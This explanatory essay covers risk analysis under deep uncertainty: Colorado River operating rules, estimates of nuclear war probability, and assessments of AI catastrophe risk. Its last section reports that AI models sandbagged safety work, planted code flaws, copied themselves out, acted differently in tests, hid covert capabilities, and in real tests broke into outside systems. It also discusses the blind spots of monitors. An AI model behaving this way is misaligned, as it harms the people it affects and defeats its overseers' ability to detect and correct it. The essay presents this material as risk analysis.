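Flows since then have fallen well below both figures. The ten years from 2012 to 2021 averaged 11.8 maf, the lowest for any decade in the record up to 2025, and both reservoirs reached record lows in August 2026. The study therefore identified a real danger, though it did not forecast whether or when the dry conditions would come. It also set no operating rules, so it did not directly affect how much water people took.

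### Testing rules for after 2026

The bureau's review of new rules was the first to apply these methods to an actual decision on the river that covered many kinds of effects. Its January 2026 draft combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, giving 1,200 futures for each set of rules. The final version, in July, used 400 futures.

The flow sequences came from five sources. The bureau used every sequence from the first three:

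- 36 that rearrange flows from 1988 to 2023
- 64 based on global climate models
- 100 that combine a drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years

It then added 50 based on a severe drought from 1576 to 1600, reconstructed from natural records, and 150 that combine older climate models with such reconstructions. An algorithm chose these 200 by repeatedly picking the sequence most different from those already in the set. This fills gaps in the range of conditions, but as a result the share of dry futures in the set does not estimate how likely a dry future is.

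The bureau measured robustness as the percentage of futures in which a set of rules met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, 10 feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam stops producing power. Another was to keep Lake Mead above 975 feet, 25 feet above the equivalent level for Hoover Dam. Specialists helped set goals for other effects, such as those on fish and air quality. The draft contained over 100 analyses covering 17 subjects.

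For scenario discovery, the bureau applied PRIM to one flow statistic at a time to keep the results easy to interpret. In the draft, it looked for the flow above which about 90 percent of futures met the goal. It then chose the statistic that best predicted failures, such as the average flow in the driest ten years.

The results below come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The percentages cover 2027 to 2039. Each flow threshold is an average flow for 2027 to 2036. If the average is at or below that threshold, a reservoir would probably fall too low at least once. "Priority" means users with older rights receive water first, and "pro rata" means users share the cuts in proportion. The preferred rules are modelling assumptions about what the government may adopt.

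| Rules | Largest planned Lower Basin cut (maf a year) | Futures in which Powell stays high enough | Powell flow threshold (maf a year) | Futures in which Mead stays high enough | Mead flow threshold (maf a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 | 32% | 14.5 |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 | 62% | 11.3 |
| Supply driven, priority | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 | 69% | 11.1 |
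| Supply driven, pro rata | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 | 81% | 9.7 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 | 72% | 10.0 |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 | 74% | 9.7 |
| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 | 77% | 10.0 |

The planned cuts include assumed reductions in deliveries to Mexico. The rules that protect Powell best release less water from it in dry years and allow cuts of 3 or 4 million acre-feet, compared with a normal Lower Basin allocation of 7.5 million. The bureau prefers a compromise. In conditions like the driest decade on record, it protects the reservoirs about as well as the strictest rules, with average cuts close to those of the supply-driven rules.

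If flows average less than 10 maf, no set of rules does well. Even under the three most protective sets, Mead would spend about half the time or more below 975 feet.

Each policy's threshold can be compared with the river's past flows. The supply-driven rules would probably fail to protect Powell at an average of 12.5 maf, and the river was that dry or drier in seven of the ten-year periods that ended between 2000 and 2025. The preferred rules have a threshold of 10.1 maf, about 15 percent below the driest decade in the record up to 2025, so the Bureau of Reclamation considers them "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" before 2037. But it also estimates that 2017 to 2026 will set a new record low of about 11.5 maf. If that flow continued, the margin, as the weapons laboratories use the term, would be 1.4 maf, but there is no agreed estimate of the uncertainty to compare it with.

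The reservoir can also fall too low when average flow is above the threshold. Under the preferred rules, Powell falls too low at some point in 42 percent of the futures, although only about a tenth of the draft's flow sequences average less than 11 maf over the whole period to 2060. Extreme averages are more common over shorter periods, and the percentages cover three more years than the thresholds. Even so, many of these failures probably occur at average flows above 10.1 maf. Ten years with an average above the threshold can include two or three very dry years, which matter a great deal when a reservoir starts nearly empty.

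### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who thinks that a rational person should express uncertainty as probabilities, can object that these methods have probabilities hidden inside them. The bureau's measure of robustness is

$$\frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400}s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the rules meet the goal in future $i$ and 0 if they do not. This is the same calculation as the probability of success when every future has a 1 in 400 chance. Analysts who choose the futures therefore influence the ranking, whether or not they mention probability.

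Suppose one policy succeeds in every ordinary future and fails in every very dry one, while another succeeds in 80 percent of ordinary futures and 60 percent of very dry ones. If very dry futures make up 10 percent of those considered, the first policy succeeds in 90 percent of all futures and the second in 78 percent. If they make up 40 percent, the figures are 60 and 72 percent. The ranking depends on the share of very dry futures and reverses when that share passes 25 percent.

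The bureau made such choices. Before picking the last 150 sequences, it removed 996 very wet ones from a group of 5,600 because it considered their high flows "dubious" and did not want them to make the whole set wetter. This was a judgement about which flows are plausible, though it may well have been a sensible one. Calling the preferred rules "reasonably unlikely" to be vulnerable is also a judgement about probability, even though it doesn't include a number.

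Pass marks have a similar effect. In the example with two policies, a pass mark of 50 favours B, which meets it in all three futures, while A meets it in two. At 60, each policy passes in two futures, and at 90, only A passes at all. Whoever sets the mark decides how much a slightly better or worse result matters.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the choice between two others, which is hard to defend as rational. At first, B is chosen because its largest regret is 20 and A's is 50. If a policy C is added that yields 150 in the wet future and nothing in the others, A's largest regret is still 50, but B's rises to 70 because B now falls 70 short of the best result in the wet future. C's largest regret is also 70, so A is now chosen.

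Defenders of robust decision making can accept much of this. Their best reply is that the flow thresholds are more useful than the percentages. For example, the Bureau of Reclamation found in its draft that the supply-driven rules would probably fail if flow averaged less than 11.9 maf over ten years. People who disagree about the chance of such a drought can each combine that finding with their own probability. The finding still depends partly on the choice of futures, because the bureau used the same futures to work out which threshold was 90 percent accurate, but it should depend on that choice much less than the percentages do.

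Some rankings also stay the same however the futures are weighted. If one set of rules protects Powell in every future where another does, and in some others too, it will score at least as high on protecting Powell whatever the probabilities. The question is then whether the extra protection is worth the larger cuts.

A Bayesian could get similar results by trying many probability distributions and reporting where the best choice changes, as in the calculation that gave 29 percent. The practical difference is that analysts using robust decision making look for the disagreements that would change the decision before asking anyone to settle them. But someone would still have to state how bad a large cut in deliveries is compared with a dam that cannot work properly in order to turn the bureau's flow thresholds into a threshold probability. The states have different interests in that comparison,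 and better modelling cannot remove those differences.

### Where the decision stands

The states did not reach an agreement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the government issued its decision on 21 August 2026, three weeks after publishing the final review. The Interior Department (2026) announced that Powell and Mead together held less water than at any time since Powell began filling in 1963.

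The government had intended to adopt rules that would last about 20 years. Without a consensus, it instead adopted a ten-year framework, and it will normally write detailed rules for two years at a time. The framework allows Lower Basin cuts of up to 3.0 maf a year, or 40 percent of the normal allocation, and annual releases from Powell of between 5 and 12 maf. This is a reasonable response to deep uncertainty, since officials can adjust the rules as they see how much water arrives. But it leaves cities and farmers less certain about how much water they will receive in five years.

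The framework has not settled who should bear the cuts. Bolster (2026), in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts*, points out that the government is cutting supplies to the Lower Basin while reductions in the Upper Basin are voluntary. The bureau expects the Upper Basin to contribute at most 0.2 million acre-feet a year. The percentage of futures in which a reservoir stays high enough does not show whether that division is fair.

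Nevada sued in August to challenge the federal plan for the Colorado River. The old agreements between the states ended on 1 October (Winslow, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*, 2026). Two weeks later Arizona asked to join Nevada's case (Casanova, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*, 2026), arguing that the plan's cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*, 2026). In early November the federal government requested more time to respond to Arizona (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026). In December the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) said the system of governance had "collapsed", with decisions by judges replacing bargaining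 between the states.

### Did the method improve the decision?

There is good evidence that people used the analysis. The Bureau of Reclamation ran six training webinars and built a website where anyone could design operating rules and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 sets of rules. According to the bureau, the website played a major part in shaping the maximum-flexibility rules and helped federal agencies set goals for Powell in the enhanced-coordination rules.

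It is harder to show that the method improved the decision. Nobody ran the same negotiation with ordinary risk percentages for comparison, and the states failed to agree. They were arguing about legal rights and who should lose water as well as about future flows, so their failure to agree does not show that the method is useless. An analysis can show the states what they would lose under each choice, but that may not make any of them willing to accept the loss.

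The bureau's main evidence is that earlier plans protected poorly against the drought, which it attributes partly to probabilistic projections that "did not convey the actual risks facing the system." The rules adopted in 2007 did prove too weak. But this is evidence against projections that relied on river flows that were too high, and a Bayesian who gave more weight to a drier climate could have avoided the same mistake.

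The single outcome observed by the end of 2036 cannot show whether a different method would have led to a better choice, but it can test some of the analysis, because the thresholds are conditional predictions. For example, if flows average 9 maf and the government follows the preferred rules, Powell should fall below 3,500 feet at least once. If it never does, something in the model or the threshold was probably wrong.

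## Nuclear war: forecasting from expert judgement and base rates

The Colorado planners had more than a century of measured river flows. No comparable record exists for nuclear war between nuclear-armed states, because there has never been one. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. There are also no governing equations for leaders' decisions in a crisis. Forecasters have 81 years without a nuclear war, a few crises that might have led to one, and the judgement of people who have studied those crises.

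### What 81 years can tell us

The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of war. If an event has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance in the next trial at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no wars in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent a year.

Laplace's rule starts from the assumption that every probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, designed to give consistent answers whether analysts work with probabilities or another scale, such as odds. It adds only half a year with a war and half a year without, so the estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6 percent.

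Because there have been no wars, the numerator consists entirely of the imaginary war that the rule adds, so halving the imaginary war halves the estimate. Over the next 20 years, Laplace's assumption implies about a 20 percent chance of war and Jeffreys's about 10 percent. If there had been ten wars, the two rules would give 13.3 and 12.8 percent a year, and the choice between them would matter little. Someone who starts out believing that such wars happen about once in 1,000 years could add one imaginary war and 999 peaceful years, which would give an estimate of 0.09 percent a year.

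The record is much better at ruling out high risks than at telling low ones apart.

| Risk of war per year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

With 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only an annual risk above about 3.6 percent. Below that level, the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

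Another objection is that only survivors can look back on the record. Imagine 100 worlds in which any nuclear war kills everyone, so survivors see a perfect record however dangerous their world is. The risk is 0.1 percent a year in half of the worlds and 3 percent in the other half. After 81 years, there are still people in about 46 of the safer worlds and 4 of the more dangerous ones. A reply to the objection is that most of the surviving worlds are the safer kind, so survivors still have reason to think theirs is too. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason as if they were picked at random from such a group.

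That dispute matters most for estimates of human extinction. Most wars between nuclear-armed states would leave many people alive to record them, so survivorship bias should distort the count of such wars much less.

### Near misses and fault trees

Counting only nuclear wars ignores how close the world came to one. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares the years without nuclear war to a coin that has landed on tails every year but sometimes teetered on its edge first. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence.

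His other comparison is with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash also began with a tyre failure that punctured a fuel tank, so the earlier partial failures had been a warning, as the eroded seals were for the Shuttle.

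In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from one such chain of events. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6 percent a year, and one that did. He then put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and used the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. At the low end, the risk is

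$$0.06\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.02\%\text{ a year}$$

and at the high end it is 0.5 percent. He called this range a lower bound, since it left out every other route to war.

His later estimate is about 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He argues that 10 percent is too high, given the peaceful record, and that 0.1 percent is too low. At 0.1 percent, the expected time before a nuclear war would be about 1,000 years, and he doubts that the world would survive the 15 or so crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that it would face in that time. His argument against 0.1 percent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. Fifteen crises would almost certainly produce a nuclear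 war if each had a one in three chance of ending in one, but the overall chance would be only 14 percent if each had a 1 in 100 chance.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model one kind of nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. From 1977 to 1983, American warning systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alerts a year. The number that became more serious alerts ranged from none to two a year. The model estimates how often such an alert would reach the American or Russian leader, and how often that leader would launch.

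| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Mean risk per year | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods as well as crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Some steps in this tree have data, but the last, a leader's decision to launch, has almost none. Barrett and colleagues knew of one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, when Russia detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For steps that have never failed, they start from the same assumption as Laplace. With one case and no launch, his rule gives a one in three chance that a leader would launch the next time. The model therefore still has the base-rate problem of estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. They acknowledge that this approach probably overstates some of the probabilities, while the routes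 to war that the model omits would make its total too low.

Their median of 0.9 percent is close to Hellman's 1 percent, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. Hellman's estimate covers every kind of nuclear war, while theirs covers only one kind and uses a crisis rate taken from his work.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk in the model would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Even if the true risk is far from 0.9 percent, the policy could still cut it substantially.

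A National Academies committee that Congress had asked to examine such methods similarly concluded, in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. It added that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. The committee did not estimate the probability itself. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out a detailed model of the ways a war could start but also gives no probability. A second National Academies report found many government analyses of particular nuclear risks but few of the overall risk of nuclear war.

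### Weighting experts by what they know

The National Academies committee also concluded that expert opinion is often the only information available about parts of this risk. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Analysts define the quantity to be estimated precisely, warn the experts about common biases, question them separately and combine their answers. The simplest method gives every expert equal weight, which is fair to the experts but ignores differences in how well they judge their own uncertainty.

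The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures those differences. Each expert first answers about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The analysts then count how many true answers fall below, between and above these values.

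| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a perfect expert | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert did by chance. Expert B's ranges were much too narrow, and six of the ten answers fell outside them. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Even if B scores twice as high as A for narrowness, A receives more than 99 percent of the total weight. Analysts can also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a set level.

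Researchers have used Cooke's method for volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where they can write seed questions that resemble the question they want answered. For nuclear war, they could ask how many missiles a country tested last year or how often a warning system failed. An expert might answer these well and still have no insight into what a frightened president would do. Cooke's method can identify experts who are overconfident about nuclear facts, but analysts must assume that the same experts are overconfident about nuclear war.

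### The forecasting competition

Forecasting tournaments apply the same idea on a larger scale. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a competition in which five university-based teams gave daily probabilities for political and economic events. The organisers scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to evaluate rain forecasts.

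The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them in probabilistic reasoning and put some of them into teams. Each year it picked the most accurate 2 percent, called them "superforecasters" and let them work together. It also used an algorithm to combine the forecasts and move the average closer to 0 or 100 percent, because each person usually has only part of the evidence. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd.

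According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat rival university teams by 30 to 70 percent, apparently meaning its Brier scores were that much lower. It also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 25 or 30 percent. These results are good evidence that some people forecast world events better than others, and that training and teamwork help.

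*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the evidence on forecasting concerns events one to six months ahead. Studies of longer forecasts have generally used easier questions, such as defence spending, for which there is plenty of data.

### Experts and superforecasters on nuclear war

In two later projects, both groups forecast the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of Tetlock's work, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast individually, then debated in teams and wrote out their reasoning, with prizes for good arguments. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance, and the median expert 8 percent, to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, defined as nuclear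 weapons killing at least 10 percent of humanity. Participants were unsure how to set a base rate for such a rare event.

Four months of debate hardly narrowed the differences between the two groups, although the participants had good reasons to persuade each other. People who share evidence and reason in the same way should move closer together, so these forecasters apparently disagreed about something the evidence could not settle, such as which starting assumption to use.

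For a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues asked more nuclear specialists for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| Group | Number of people | Median | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

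The median superforecaster's estimate works out at about 0.05 percent a year for a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate was equivalent to 0.06 percent a year up to 2050 for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million. The larger catastrophe cannot be more likely, because it would also count as one that kills at least 10 million. The two groups of superforecasters were not identical and answered two years apart, but the comparison suggests that such small probabilities are not precise.

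Individual forecasts also show huge differences that the medians leave out. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the next month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explored the reasons in three workshops with 36 specialists and forecasters. Participants read about invented crises that had killed 25 people, and estimated the chance that each would escalate through five further stages, ending in a nuclear attack on an American state. In one crisis with China, their estimates for that final stage differed by a factor of about $10^{20}$, partly because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together. If one person gives each of five stages a 10 percent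 chance and another gives each 1 percent, their overall estimates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion. Participants' field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

They agreed somewhat more about where to intervene. Their answers implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Carnegie therefore suggests more work on preventing early alerts, which it considers a neglected way to reduce the risk.

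### Why a good record does not settle it

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2045 or 2100, but by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy on these questions was not significantly linked to beliefs about long-term risks. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' lower estimate of nuclear risk or the experts' higher one.

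AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as skilled people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, which was far from statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). AI can answer thousands of questions, so researchers could test its calibration on rare events more thoroughly than a person's, but it has no more nuclear wars to learn from than people do.

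Success in a tournament also depends little on estimating very small probabilities accurately, which is the skill needed to forecast nuclear war. A forecaster who says 5 percent when the true chance is 1 percent worsens their expected Brier score by $(0.05-0.01)^2$, or 0.0016. Saying 70 percent when the true chance is 50 percent worsens it by 0.04, which is 25 times as much. Someone can therefore win by forecasting fairly uncertain events well, even if they overestimate the chance of very unlikely ones fivefold.

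Outcomes could in principle separate a 1 percent forecaster from a 5 percent forecaster. Each period without a catastrophe favours the first, because that forecaster gave it a 99 percent chance and the other gave it 95 percent. The ratio is only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. To reach odds of 20 to 1, we need

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^n=20$$

which gives $n\approx 73$, if no catastrophe happens in any of them. A single catastrophe would favour the 5 percent forecaster by a factor of five. Taking this into account, the evidence would on average reach 20 to 1 after about 70 independent trials if the 5 percent forecaster is right, and about 120 if the 1 percent forecaster is.

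Each trial of the 2024 question lasts about 20 years, so this would take roughly 1,500 to 2,400 years. If no catastrophe occurs before 2045, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should favour the first by only 51 to 49.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters faster feedback by awarding points for predicting what other forecasters will say. Williams and colleagues included such questions in their survey and cite evidence that this method can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. That evidence has to come from questions with known answers. On nuclear war, a forecaster could predict the experts' median perfectly even if the experts were wrong by a factor of ten.

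### The case for using the numbers anyway

Governments already act on such probabilities. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Carnegie writes that this fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

Describing a probability in words can mislead readers at least as much as giving a number. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US military chiefs estimated a 30 percent chance of success but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Giving a number avoids this ambiguity, although it can make forecasters seem more certain than they are.

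Rough numbers can also be enough to make a decision. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote a crisis communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Combining the median answers gives a crude estimate of what the money would achieve.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
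| Reduction in that chance if the network exists | A quarter | 15% |
| Increase in the chance of getting the network | 10 points | 8 points |
| Expected lives saved, at 10 million per catastrophe | 12,500 | 1,200 |
| Cost per life saved | $40,000 | About $420,000 |

The groups differ by a factor of ten, but US agencies typically approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved, so both groups' answers support spending the money. The calculation depends on guesses about the network, which nobody has tested either. If a policy cost 20 times as much and did the same good, the cost per life saved would be $800,000 using the experts' answers and about $8 million using the superforecasters'. The disagreement about the risk of nuclear war could then determine whether the policy is worth funding.

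## Catastrophe from advanced AI: estimating risk without an agreed model

Researchers disagree about what a catastrophe from advanced AI would be, whereas people who disagree about the probability of nuclear war at least agree on what would count as one. Some researchers worry mainly that people will use AI systems to build weapons, and others that the systems will escape human control and act against human interests. The probability of losing control is harder to estimate because it depends on how the systems themselves will act.

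AI developers know the exact arithmetic that a trained system, which they call a model, uses to compute the next word of a text, and the exact rule by which training adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. They can also predict fairly well, using formulas fitted to earlier training runs, how accurately a bigger model will predict text. But they have no equation that links a model's training to its conduct, such as whether it will break a rule when nobody is watching.

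There is also no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares its scores with those of Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was ahead by about a month's normal progress. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Neither result measures danger, and the first suggests a small advance while the second suggests a large one.

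AI models also change quickly. A warhead design stays in service for decades, but Anthropic released a new model between the date its August assessment covered and the assessment's publication. An AI model may also recognise a test and act differently in it, whereas a steel plate behaves the same way in a laboratory as anywhere else.

The opposite confusion, mistaking real systems for simulated ones, has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. It is hard to infer from these tests how a model would act if it knew its targets were real.

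### What people do instead

Developers test what a model can do and compare the results with thresholds at which they have promised stronger safeguards. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

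A second approach is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman explained in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team listed nine pathways to disaster, defended a few dozen small claims about the models and safeguards, and then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway. Outsiders have begun similar work. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

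Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which NASA used for the Shuttle. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to start from a system's abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. The method follows the logic of an event tree. Shuttle analysts could often use test records to estimate the chance that a valve would stick, but most of the numbers on an AI pathway come from judgement.

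Trends provide some measurements. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The original trend, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. According to METR (2026), time horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every

$$\frac{9}{\log_2 6}\approx 3.5\text{ months}$$

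Over two years, the time horizon grows 11-fold at the older rate and about 120-fold at the newer one, so the forecast depends heavily on which past period one extrapolates from. One of the measure's main authors also warns that people overstate its precision. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about 34 percent of the tasks in one of the collections METR drew on have public solutions, which may have been in models' training data.

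Finally, in the 2022 forecasting tournament that also covered nuclear risk, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

### Anthropic's assessment of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is among the most detailed risk assessments any AI developer has published. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2. Its first part is about misalignment. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has set for the model. This definition includes misalignment that nobody can observe, so misalignment may stay hidden even while it is causing harm.

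Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. The company then divides the risk from these pathways into three parts, according to whether the misalignment is known, unknown and present in a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), or unknown and confined to particular situations ("context-dependent"). Each part is a product:

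$$\text{risk}=P(\text{it exists})\times\text{expected harm if so}\times\text{share of harm not prevented}$$

Two further terms cover pathways not on the list and misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose.

Anthropic rates these factors in words, so the numbers in the table are invented to show how the argument works, with harm measured in catastrophes. The last two columns depend on the company's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight.

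| Misalignment | Anthropic's view | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low and safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe | 1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are somewhat likely to work | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low and safeguards would probably work | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
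| Total | | 0.1% | 3.7% |

If Claim 1 is false, nearly every factor gets worse at once, because the absence of warning signs is good evidence only about models that cannot hide them. This is the same problem as the fire that disables a spacecraft's main and backup power together. With these numbers, a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is false raises the total risk from 0.1 percent to about 0.46 percent, and four-fifths of that total comes from the case in which the claim is false.

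The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing the steps down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only when it was safe to do so. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise these tests and hide the abilities, though he thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the report's limitations.

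The company bases its claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on its experience with earlier models trained in similar ways. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot. The report includes a review by Claude, which also raises Mowshowitz's concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests themselves.

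Part of the argument about safeguards is that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and monitors need to catch it only once. If monitors have an independent 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, they have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30. But if there is a 20 percent chance that they cannot detect that kind of action at all, the figure drops to 77 percent, and it cannot exceed 80 percent however many attempts the model makes.

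Anthropic has had such blind spots. It found three of the four break-ins only in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed a group of records, including one of a break-in from January. A later scan of 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four known incidents shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the scan detects at least 47 percent of incidents of that kind.

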